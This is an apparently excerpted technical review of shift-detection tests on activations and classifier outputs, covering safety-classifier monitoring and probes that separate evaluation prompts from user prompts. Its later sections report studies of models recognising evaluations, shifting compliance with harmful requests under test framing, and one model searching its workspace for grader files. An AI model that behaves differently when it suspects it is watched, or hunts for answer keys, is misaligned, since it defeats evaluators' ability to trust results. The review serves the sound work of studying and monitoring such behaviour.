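Researchers measure the power of a shift test by changing a trained network's inputs in a known way and counting how often the test detects the change. Most of these experiments use small image classifiers. Those most relevant to the chat assistant use language models of about 8 billion parameters, but these models classify text instead of answering users.

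### Testing a classifier's outputs

Rabanser and colleagues ran their comparison on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object). They changed the test images in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing images of one class. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They then compared samples of 10 to 10,000 of these images with unchanged ones, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

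They mainly wanted to find out which numbers to test. They tried the raw pixels and several ways of reducing each image to 32 numbers, including principal components and autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. They also tried the outputs of a trained image classifier, which gives each image a probability for each of ten classes. The table gives the share of shifts that some of these combinations detected, averaged over all the changes.

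| Test and what it compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS, raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS, 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| KS, ten output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared, predicted class only | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier-based test | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD, autoencoder with random weights | 43% | 61% | not run |

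The KS test on the classifier's output probabilities did best overall. Lipton and other co-authors had earlier developed this idea for label shift, calling it *black-box shift detection*. Suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" to 90% of dog photos and 20% of cat photos. If dogs rise from half of the photos to 80%, the share labelled "dog" rises from 55% to 76%. If the classifier instead labelled 60% of both kinds "dog", the share would stay at 60% and the change would go undetected. In general, the outputs reveal every label shift if the classifier's confusion matrix, which records how often it gives each label to each class, is invertible.

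That argument doesn't cover noise or rotation, because they change how images of each class look. The method still detected many such changes, which Rabanser and colleagues present as an empirical finding without a theory behind it. Running only ten tests keeps the Bonferroni correction small, which explains part of the advantage. It can't be the main reason, because the threshold for 32 tests is only about 9% higher than for ten, and principal components did much worse. A more likely reason is that the classifier has learned the differences between the classes, so damage to an image often changes the classifier's confidence. Testing only the predicted class, which omits this confidence, detected far fewer shifts.

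Changes to a small share of the images were hard to detect. When a change affected 10% of the images, the KS test on output probabilities detected it 25% of the time with 100 images, 54% with 1,000 and 66% with 10,000. About 600 images in each sample would have been enough if one output had completely separated the changed images from the others, but most real changes overlap with the original data, so detecting them takes more images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead when only a tenth of the inputs are unusual.

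### Testing layers before the output

A classifier's outputs keep only the information needed to choose a class, so earlier layers may contain more evidence of a shift. Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MAGDiff* using what they call activation graphs. A layer's activation graph is the table of all products *wᵢⱼaᵢ*, where *aᵢ* is the activation of unit *i* in that layer and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight connecting it to unit *j* in the next layer. Each product is the amount that unit *i* contributes to unit *j*.

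For each class, they average these tables over training images of that class. They then measure how far a new image's table is from each average. This gives ten distances per image, and they run a KS test on each with a Bonferroni correction. The distance to a class simplifies to

√( Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖² · (aᵢ − āᵢ)² )

where āᵢ is the class's mean activation for unit *i*, and ‖wᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared weights leading out of that unit. The method is therefore a test on distances between ordinary activation vectors, and units with a strong effect on the next layer count for more.

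Arnal and colleagues compared this with the KS test on output probabilities on five image datasets, adding noise, blur or geometric distortion. With samples of 100 images, their distances detected 40.7% of shifts on average and the outputs detected 24.7%. With 1,000 images, the figures were 80.4% and 59.2%. These averages are useful only for comparing the two methods, because the team chose the strengths of the shifts to range from almost undetectable to very easy to detect.

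The gap was largest for weak changes. When the team added faint noise to half of the MNIST images, tests on 1,000 images detected the change 99.9% of the time using activation distances and 6.1% of the time using outputs.

An earlier layer was sometimes better still. On FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, the distances at the last layer had 44.9% power, slightly less than the outputs at 46.2%, while the distances two layers earlier had 53.7%. On MNIST, the last layer had 51.9%, the outputs 25.1% and the earlier layer 56.4%. These results fit the argument that each layer can discard evidence of a change, although the best layer depends on the network and the shift.

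Activation distances had no advantage when only the proportions of the classes changed. Arnal and colleagues had expected this, since the outputs already summarise the network's information about the class. Testing the outputs and distances together didn't help much, which they attribute to the stricter Bonferroni correction.

An operator can't copy the method directly, because a chat assistant has no fixed set of classes. The operator could instead group the reference prompts by topic and measure each live request's distance from the average of each group. The operator would have to choose the groups before looking at live traffic.

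### Trivial differences in large samples

MNIST comes with an official division into training and test images, which most users treat as random. When Rabanser and colleagues tested it, they detected a shift between the two sets. Many of the most unusual test images showed the digit 6, so they compared the sixes in both sets. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A KS test gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. The difference is real, but when they checked whether it was harmful, they found that it did not harm the classifier's performance.

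With enough data, a two-sample test will detect many differences of this kind. Ayers, Ramanan and Khan (2025), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing*, deal with this by using small subsets. They tested the hidden activations of three MNIST classifiers: a simple fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. Their procedure for each activation has four steps:

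1. Divide the 10,000 reference values and the 10,000 new ones into random subsets of 500.
2. Sort each pair of subsets into histograms with the same 30 bins.
3. Compute the chi-squared statistic, Σ (observed − expected)²/expected, with the new counts as observed and the reference counts as expected. The subset passes if this is below 49.6, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate.
4. Pass the activation if more than half of its 20 subsets pass.

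The final figure is the share of activations that pass. Smaller subsets help because they make the test less sensitive. At the 5% level, a KS test on one number can detect a gap of about 0.02 with two samples of 10,000, but only gaps above about 0.09 with two samples of 500. The subset size therefore sets a tolerance implicitly. An operator would do better to choose the tolerance explicitly, because a subset size of 500 has no connection to an acceptable rate of harmful answers.

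The procedure also raised many alarms without any added drift. With a 1% false alarm rate per subset, nearly all activations should have passed on ordinary test images, but only 60% to 77% did, depending on the network. The small difference between the official training and test images may explain some of this. A more likely cause is the formula, which treats the expected counts as exact even though they come from a random subset of 500. This roughly doubles the statistic, so with 30 well-filled bins it would average about 58 when nothing has changed, which is above the threshold. The two-sample version of the chi-squared test avoids this problem by dividing by the combined counts.

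The test still detected large changes. When Ayers and colleagues inverted the images so that black became white, accuracy dropped from about 90% to between 5% and 11%, and at most 0.5% of activations passed. As they added more noise, the pass rate and accuracy declined together. They conclude that the pass rate is a reliable indicator of lost performance, but both kinds of drift in the experiment were harmful, so it can't show whether the test distinguishes harmful drift from harmless drift.

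### Detected shifts that leave accuracy unchanged

Tests can also detect shifts that do little or no damage to a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues split photographs of 100 objects by viewing angle, with 0° to 175° in one sample and 180° to 355° in the other. The tests detected the difference and raised no alarm when the photographs were shuffled, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles.

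Blur had a similar effect in the experiments by Arnal and colleagues. It barely reduced accuracy on MNIST, but when they applied the strongest blur to half of the images, the test on activation distances detected it 92% of the time with 100 images. The KS test on outputs detected it 5% of the time. For an operator who only wants to know whether the accuracy result still applies, the KS test therefore gave fewer unnecessary alarms.

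*Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest example with language models. It studies Sentiment140, a collection of tweets for training and testing models that label text as positive or negative. The collection's creators labeled the 1.6 million training tweets automatically from emoticons, which they then removed from the text. Human annotators labeled the 359 test tweets, which mention chosen subjects. The two sets come from different populations of tweets, although they look similar.

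Vargas and colleagues ran both sets through six language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, and took the final-layer activations. They reduced these to two principal components and plotted them. For five of the six models, the two sets formed visibly different clouds. They call this check an "ad hoc qualitative measure" rather than a test.

A further experiment resembles a classifier-based test. A linear probe trained on GPT-2's activations for 200 tweets from each set identified the source of 91.4% of 319 held-out tweets. With that many held-out tweets, a two-sample test would raise an alarm at about 55% accuracy. When GPT-2 had random weights instead of trained ones, the probe still reached 86.9%. Most of the separation therefore didn't depend on what GPT-2 had learned about language, and may reflect simple properties such as length or common words.

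The shift did not lower accuracy. Vargas and colleagues trained GPT-2 to classify sentiment on 20,000 of the emoticon tweets. It was right on 83.5% of other emoticon tweets and 84.1% of the hand-labelled ones. A probe that is 91.4% accurate implies a total variation distance of at least 0.83, so the total variation bound would allow accuracy to change by 83 percentage points, but it changed by 0.6. The two accuracies may be this close partly by luck, because emoticons are unreliable labels and probably lower the measured accuracy on the emoticon tweets.

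To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues used the heuristic described earlier, which measures accuracy on the most distinctive new inputs. It correctly classified the shift in the rotated objects, and it also identified distortions of MNIST images that did reduce accuracy. It needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer labels than there were samples, or roughly 10 to 100 labels for 10,000 images.

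The heuristic measures accuracy on the most unusual inputs, which may differ from accuracy on all live traffic. It can also miss a small harmful shift that coincides with a large harmless one. If the chat assistant launches in Brazil in the same week that a few users discover a harmful trick, the requests that look most unusual may all be ordinary questions in Portuguese, and staff would label those and find nothing wrong.

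### Output scores of four safety classifiers

Leong tested text rather than images, and streams of inputs rather than single samples. The study used four safety classifiers, which are models that score how likely a text is to be harmful. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion. Llama Guard's activation vectors have 4,096 coordinates, the same as the chat assistant's.

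Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 inputs of a new kind. There were five kinds:

- harmful prompts that another model had paraphrased
- harmful prompts in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore
- harmful passages inside long, mostly harmless texts
- real jailbreak prompts from public collections
- harmful prompts ending in a string of machine-optimised characters

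The experiment had 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of input, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. The monitor applied a KS test to the classifier's scores. Leong counted a run as a *control-validated detection* if the alarm came after the new inputs began and the monitor raised no alarm on a paired stream of harmless prompts.

By this standard, the monitor succeeded in 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, and the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms. In 68 of them the alarm came before any new input had arrived, and in 45 the monitor also raised an alarm on the harmless stream (seven had both problems). False alarm rates on the harmless streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa. Leong notes that these rates are not independent estimates, because some of the same prompts had also been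 used to set the thresholds.

With a window of 100 inputs, the alarm came on average 39.7 inputs after the change, when about 40% of the window was new inputs. With a window of 200, it took 45.6 inputs, or 23% of the window. The study therefore provides evidence about large changes in traffic, and these averages don't show how the monitor would respond to a new use that stays at 1% or 5% of traffic.

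Detection speed depended on the combination of classifier and shift. Paraphrased prompts set off an alarm after about 28 inputs with DeBERTa but 86 with ShieldGemma. For prompts with optimised endings, it took 37 inputs with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. An operator who measures a monitor's power on one model therefore can't assume it has the same power on another.

The number of reference scores also affected detection. In one experiment with DeBERTa, the share of paraphrased prompts rose gradually to 30%. With 100 reference scores, the KS test detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. With 500, the alarm threshold dropped from 0.292 to 0.187 and the test detected the change in all 10. Leong originally claimed that a betting test did better in this experiment, but withdrew the claim after finding that the KS test did at least as well with the same reference scores.

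The 800 runs have limited variety because each classifier scored only 2,520 distinct prompts, which the runs arranged in different orders. Some inputs also differed from their descriptions. Between 14% and 30% of the paraphrased and Singlish examples that Leong checked were refusals from the model asked to rewrite the prompts. The software kept only the first 1,000 characters of each text, which removed the entire harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still succeeded in 78% to 95% of runs with the long texts, largely by detecting a shift to harmless text in a different style.

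A detected shift in this experiment is a sign that the classifier is working and no evidence that it has lost accuracy. The study compared new, mostly harmful prompts with harmless ones. A classifier that works well gives the harmful prompts higher scores, and the KS test detects that rise. If the classifier had mistaken all the new prompts for harmless ones, its scores might hardly have changed.

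### Activations of the safety classifiers

A test on activations might detect new inputs even when the output score stays the same. Leong applied MMD to the activations of the layer before the output, for all four classifiers, three kinds of shift and ten seeds. The test raised an alarm in all 120 streams, in the first full window of 100 inputs after the change.

Leong measured false alarms on 30 windows of harmless prompts for each classifier. There were none for ShieldGemma, one (3.3%) for each of the two small classifiers and three (10%) for Llama Guard. These estimates are imprecise because there were so few windows. Even if the true rate were 9.5%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 windows.

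MMD's perfect detection rate comes from an easy case, because Leong ran it only on windows made up entirely of new inputs. The KS windows could mix old and new inputs, so the two tests' detection times are not comparable. If only 10% of a window's inputs were new, the squared MMD would be a hundredth as large, and the study doesn't show whether the test would still detect them.

The classifiers also suited the task because they were trained to separate harmful text from harmless text, and the shift was from harmless to mostly harmful text. That distinction should be clearest in the layer just before the output. A chat assistant has a different training objective, and the next shift in its traffic may have nothing to do with harm, so the result is closer to an upper limit on power than to a typical value.

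### False alarms on mixed harmless traffic

The harmless prompts in the main experiment all came from one dataset, WildGuardMix, which the two small classifiers had also trained on. Real traffic is more varied, so Leong assembled 3,768 harmless prompts from five sources, including general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. About half still came from WildGuardMix. On this mixture, the KS monitor's false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

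Creative writing caused most of the increase. DeBERTa scored 62% of the creative prompts as unsafe, and Leong removed these before the experiment. The remaining prompts had low scores, but their distribution was different enough from the reference to trigger the monitor. Keeping the high-scoring prompts would probably have made the mixture even less like the reference.

When Leong set the threshold again using a representative sample of the mixture, the false alarm rate fell to 2.6%. An operator can do the same with past traffic, but the higher threshold will miss more real changes. Leong reports no detection rates at the new threshold for this experiment, so the loss of power is unknown. The experiment also covered only one of the four classifiers.

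### Reweighting after an alarm

After an alarm, Leong tried to correct for the shift with importance weighting. The aim was to give each input a set of labels that contains the true label 90% of the time. The set can contain "harmless", "harmful", both or neither. Leong used 300 reference examples with known labels to set how cautious the method should be, giving more weight to examples that resemble the new inputs.

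To find the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression to tell new activations from reference ones and used its odds as an estimate of the density ratio. Leong kept the weights between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It gave every reference example almost no chance of being new, so every weight ended up at 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the correction had almost no effect.

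An operator could easily overlook this failure. A common check on importance weights is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which drops when a few examples have most of the weight. When all the weights are 0.1, it equals 300, the highest possible value. An operator who looked only for low values would conclude that the weights were fine.

DeBERTa was the exception. Weighting raised the share of sets that contained the true label from 39.5% to 78.5% with paraphrased prompts, but had little effect with prompts that had optimised endings.

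Perfect separation may mean that the new inputs have nothing in common with the reference, in which case no weights can help. It may instead mean that the regression fitted accidental patterns, which is easy when there are more coordinates than examples. To find out which, Leong ran a control without any shift, randomly dividing harmless reference activations into groups of 300 and 200 and training the same regression to tell them apart.

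For Text-Moderation, the regression classified 94% of its training examples correctly, but its AUC on held-out examples was 0.53. The AUC is the chance that the regression scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The regression had therefore learned almost only noise, yet 30% of the weights were at the lower limit. Reducing the activations from 768 coordinates to 8 principal components left no weights at the limit.

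The control shows that some of the collapse came from having too many coordinates. The rest may come from the shift itself, since nearly all the weights reached the limit when there was a real change. The same control produced no collapse on DeBERTa, even though it has the same number of coordinates and basic architecture as Text-Moderation. Leong could not run the control on the two large classifiers.

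For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, Leong instead reduced the activations to 32 principal components before estimating the weights. On the jailbreak prompts, the share of sets containing the true label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 components, the weights for both models collapsed again.

These gains may overstate how well the correction worked. All the labelled reference examples were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so no weighting of the reference examples could show how the classifiers behave on harmful text. A set that contains both labels is always correct, and weighting may have improved the figures mainly by making the method return such sets more often. Leong did not measure how often it did.

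The chat assistant's operator would face the same problem, with only 4,000 vectors for 4,096 coordinates. Before using a classifier's odds as weights, the operator should check the classifier's accuracy on held-out data and run a no-shift control on two random halves of the reference data.

### Power in activation space

These experiments show that large changes in the inputs usually produce detectable changes in activations. In most of them, at least half of the sample was new. The smallest share of images that Rabanser and colleagues altered with noise or distortion was 10%, and their tests missed about a third of those changes with 10,000 images. For a use that makes up 1% of traffic, operators still have to rely on the sample-size calculations given earlier.

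Whether a test detects a change depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) evaluated KS tests with a Bonferroni correction on artificial data. As the test conditions became easier, the miss rate for a change in the variables' means fell from 91% to zero, but the miss rate for a change in how the variables vary together was 95% in all four settings. A test with a 5% false alarm rate also raises no alarm 95% of the time when nothing has changed, so the KS tests had no power to detect this second kind of change. The example of chemical instructions illustrated the same weakness of testing coordinates one at a time.

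High power also doesn't show that a test uses what the model has learned. The probe on GPT-2 with random weights separated the tweets almost as well as the probe on trained GPT-2, and in the image experiments MMD worked best on representations from an autoencoder with random weights. An operator can check whether the trained activations add anything by running the same test on a copy of the model with random weights, or on simple features such as length and word counts.

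A test's power depends on the model, the layer and the change, so the operator has to measure it on the system in use. One way is to take stored windows of ordinary traffic, replace 1%, 5% or 20% of the requests with examples of a known new use, and count the alarms. The background traffic should be as mixed as it is in practice, and some of the added requests should be harmless. An operator who also scores the assistant's answers can see which alarms coincide with a change in the rate of harmful answers.

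## Experiments that separate evaluation prompts from user prompts

An operator who uses the evaluation prompts as the reference sample tests whether their activations differ from those of user requests. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind, but to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them than it does with users. The researchers train probes to separate the activations of evaluation prompts from those of deployment prompts, which are usually real user messages from public collections.

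### Probes as two-sample tests

A researcher can run a classifier-based two-sample test of a benchmark against user traffic by training a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from user messages by their activations, then checking it on held-out examples of both.

Many studies instead fix the probe's direction with a separate set of questions and then compute each prompt's score along that direction. This amounts to a two-sample test on a single number. The studies mostly report the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. If the AUC is *A*, the KS distance between the two groups' scores is at least

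1 − √(2(1 − A))

With 200 prompts in each group, the KS threshold at a 5% false alarm rate is 0.136, so the test raises an alarm whenever the AUC is above about 0.63.

### Probes on models of different sizes

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model with 80 layers. They gave the model 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", each once with the answer yes and once with the answer no. Their probe was the difference between the average activations at the two answers. They then used it to score 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which mixes benchmark-style questions with real user requests. Each prompt's score was the average of the probe's scores on its tokens.

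The probe reached an AUC of 0.816 at layer 23. Random directions reached 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe detects more than superficial differences. They also applied it to prompts from four deception evaluations. It classified all the prompts from an insider-trading scenario as test-like, along with 94% of those about hiding capabilities and 81% of the role-plays, but only 37% of a set of short scenarios that reward lying.

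Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same questions and SAD prompts on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they took the layer whose AUC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. This distance grew with model size, roughly as a power law, though Gemma-3-27B deviated from its family's pattern. The team left the Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results looked anomalous and earlier work had suggested that these models had seen benchmark data in training. Results also depended on the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. One 20-billion-parameter model had a much higher peak with its default template than with two others.

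The widest survey is *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which applied this kind of probe to 35 open models. The best layer was typically just before the middle of the network (median relative depth 0.46). The probe's AUC at that layer ranged from 0.60 to 0.86 across models, with a median of about 0.73. A 1-billion-parameter Llama had the highest AUC, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.72 and Qwen3-14B reached at most 0.70. These results therefore don't show the growth with size that Chaudhary and colleagues found.

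All three studies chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they reported the AUC. This matters a lot because the average AUC over all layers in the survey was between 0.46 and 0.66, close to guessing for most models.

### Differences in wording

The SAD prompts are easy to separate without a language model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, trained a classifier on only the words in each prompt and reached an AUC of 0.993. Words like "choices" indicated a test prompt, while words like "write" and "me" indicated a user prompt. The baselines that Nguyen and colleagues used, length and special characters, were therefore weak.

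Noël also scrambled the probe by randomly swapping the yes and no activations for each question. The resulting directions carry no information about evaluation, but on four Qwen2.5 models they still reached 70% to 116% of the distance from 0.5 that Manek had reported in an earlier study. When two sets of prompts differ in so many ways, almost any direction picks up some of the difference, especially if the researcher can choose among dozens of layers.

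The results also depend on the wording used to build the probe. Noël wrote six ways of presenting a task as an evaluation and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then built a probe from each of the 36 combinations, keeping the tasks identical. Across the four models, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, so larger models could appear more or less aware of tests depending on the wording. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held up better. Correcting for the choice of layer lowered its correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56, although Noël did not run the scrambled control on their 15 models.

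A probe trained directly on the two kinds of prompt separates them far better than a direction fixed in advance. For Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the fixed direction in Nayan and colleagues' survey had an AUC of 0.71 at its best layer, while a logistic regression trained on SAD activations reached 0.996. The regression's AUC stayed above 0.98 when Nayan and colleagues added text telling the model that it was in a test or had to answer in a set format. They see this as evidence that the model represents the distinction regardless of format. But the original prompts were left intact, so they still contained the words that distinguished the two kinds.

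### The format confound

Benchmark questions differ from user messages in purpose, but also in layout. Many have lettered options or a fixed template, and few users write that way. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design that crosses the source of a prompt with its format:

- **Benchmark questions:** items from three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
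- **User messages:** opening messages from ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations.
- **Conversational test prompts:** opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue.
- **User messages in benchmark format:** ShareGPT messages that another language model rewrote as multiple-choice or structured word problems.

Devbunova trained logistic regression probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each prompt's last token. The standard probe's training set contained only benchmark questions and user messages, 1,076 of each, matched for length. The paired probe's training set contained all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

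| Probe | Benchmark questions | Conversational test prompts | User messages | User messages in benchmark format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe labelled nearly all the reformatted user messages as evaluation and none of the conversational test prompts, so it was detecting format. The results were almost the same at the other layers. Tone made no difference. When the rewriting model put user messages into formal academic prose without a template, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

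The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because its training data included both conversational sources, so it may have learned to tell MuTual from ShareGPT. The first line of a scripted dialogue contains little to show that it belongs to a test, and Devbunova describes these lines as an approximation.

Nayan and colleagues tested probes on Devbunova's prompts. The probes were built from the yes-and-no questions, without data from any of the four sources. Across ten Gemma models, the best layer had an AUC of 0.63 to 0.75, but the average over layers was 0.46 to 0.60. Some separation may therefore remain once format is balanced, though the choice of layer could explain part of it. Nayan and colleagues also asked models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The best AUC was 0.62. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUC of 0.64 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.49 on these prompts,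 no better than guessing.

Small models also cite mostly format when they explain their classifications. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six models classify prompts as test or real use and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the reasons concerned layout or artificial details such as made-up website names. In models with around 12 billion parameters, the share was about 60%, and most of the other reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered. A stated reason may not be the cause of an answer, but these results agree with the probe experiments. They also suggest that matching the format of evaluation and user prompts would remove less of the difference between them for larger models.

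### What a rejection says about transfer

A test that compares a typical benchmark with live traffic will nearly always find a statistically significant difference. If a probe separates the two with 99% accuracy on held-out prompts, five such prompts are usually enough, because the probe classifies all five correctly 95% of the time, while guessing does so only 3% of the time. For OpenAI's models, a detector used by Williams and colleagues classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluation transcripts as evaluations, but only 5.38% of production conversations.

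Such a rejection gives little information about whether the result transfers. Suppose the operator's 3,000 evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics, and users ask about the same topics in plain sentences. The total variation distance is close to 1, so the bound allows any rate of harmful answers in deployment from 0% to 100%, even though the assistant may well answer both versions of a question equally safely. The test also has no value as a monitor, because it is already rejecting when a harmful new use appears months later.

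Some safety benchmarks look much more like user messages. Both of Devbunova's probes labelled all 920 prompts from two collections of harmful requests as deployment, probably because most are short and direct and have no template. A two-sample test comparing such a benchmark with live traffic would depend less on layout, but it would still reject if harmful requests were common in the benchmark and rare in the traffic.

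The operator can reduce the effect of format by rewriting the evaluation prompts in the style of user messages and scoring the answers again. The operator can also follow the paired design and train the classifier on every request in both formats, so that it can't rely on format. Any remaining difference is then more likely to come from content, although traces of the rewriting model's style could also separate the samples.

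### When a recognised test changes behaviour

Removing format from the comparison is a mistake if the model's behaviour depends on format. Suppose the assistant refuses every dangerous request that looks like a benchmark question but answers 4% of those that arrive as ordinary messages. If 5% of live requests are dangerous, 0.2% of live answers are harmful, twice the upper bound from the evaluation. The model treats the same text the same way in both settings, so this is covariate shift, and the format difference that separates the samples also determines whether harmful answers can occur. An operator who dismisses the alarm as a formatting difference would miss the failure.

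The activations look the same whether the difference is harmless or harmful. To find out which it is, the operator has to give the model the same requests with and without signs of a test and compare the answers.

Nayan and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on 35 models with harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. The models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, a change that would make models look safer in an evaluation than they are in use. But it fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt instead added that the situation was real, so the models may have responded to a warning of any kind rather than to being tested. Only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing showed a significant effect, though some effects were large. For example, calling the situation hypothetical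 raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30 percentage points.

They also gave an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model 2,587 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as real and once as hypothetical. The model clearly refused 16.5% of the real versions and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones. Compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%, because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. An operator would therefore see a substantial failure of transfer when counting refusals but almost none when counting harmful answers.

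Other studies also suggest that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models, and that Knecht and colleagues found that awareness expressed in a model's output had a limited effect on its behaviour. The effect may depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) divides the awareness that models express in their reasoning into several framings that affect behaviour differently, and recommends reporting each separately.

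A probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which models are affected. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across models, and only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests (ρ = −0.79). A probe's accuracy in separating evaluation prompts from user prompts, based on a model's activations, was not significantly correlated with the model's ability to recognise tests.

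### Awareness in activations and in words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what probes detect with what models write. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", and scored each prompt at its last token. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and 100 user messages from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. At the best layer, the probe separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.7 for every model.

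The models' answers rarely showed awareness of being in an evaluation. Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers from each model to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model rated how clearly each answer showed this awareness. The share of answers with any sign of it ranged from 0.17% for Nemotron3-49B to 6.1% for Olmo3-32B.

The probe's score was also a poor predictor of which answers would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 for all models and layers, partly because such answers are rare. For Qwen3-32B, which had the highest correlation, about 5% of answers showed any awareness of being tested, so even a probe that ranked all of those above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. But random directions reached 0.134 on the same model and did better than the probe on four of the six models.

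Heidari and colleagues argue that surface features are unlikely to explain the separation, because the 16 pairs match in style and content. This matching makes the direction less likely to reflect surface features, but MASK and WildChat still differ in topic, style and length. Noël's scrambled probes show that even a meaningless direction can separate prompt sets that differ this much. Surface differences may also explain why the base Olmo3 models, which have only learned to predict text, already separated the two sets to some extent. The separation became stronger after the first stage of training on example answers.

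*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes predict when a model will emit a marker used as a sign of evaluation awareness. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Directions built from contrasting prompts, like those in most of the earlier studies, had medians of 0.45 to 0.56 and did worse than chance on WildChat. A probe that separates benchmarks from user messages can therefore be nearly useless for predicting when a model treats a prompt as a test.

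Developers can also compare what a model writes in evaluations with what it writes to users. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Another model checked Beam's reasoning and final answers for statements that Beam was being tested. These statements were about as common on the company's conversational and agentic safety evaluations as on deployment prompts from WildChat. They were more common on the jailbreak evaluation, as Reflection expected, because Beam sometimes writes that the user is attempting a jailbreak, which may help it to resist.

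This comparison is more relevant to transfer than a test on whole activation vectors, because a difference in layout counts only if the model remarks on it. But it has less power when such remarks are rare. To distinguish a rate of 6% from one of 3% with 80% power, an operator needs about 750 answers to each set of prompts. The WildChat messages come from ChatGPT users, whose requests may differ from those Beam receives.

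Reflection points out that a model may recognise a test without saying so. Beam's behaviour also varied between evaluations. In a DNA design task, it was one of the two most active of 13 models in discussing how the task would be graded and searching its workspace for information about the evaluation, including files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. The searches found nothing useful. In separate audits for dangerous behaviour, Reflection discarded runs in which its judge flagged the model as having noticed the test, so the published rates cover only the remaining runs.

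## Experiments with tests that track errors instead of inputs

An operator can also monitor the quantity that the evaluation measured. This kind of test checks whether the rate of harmful answers has risen by more than a stated margin, instead of comparing live activations with reference activations. A change of topic or format then causes no alarm unless the rate changes too. Concept shift also becomes detectable, because someone who checks the answers will notice when a new law has made one wrong. The main obstacle is the work of judging the answers. Researchers call such judgements, or any other record of the true outcome, labels.

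### Monitoring judged answers

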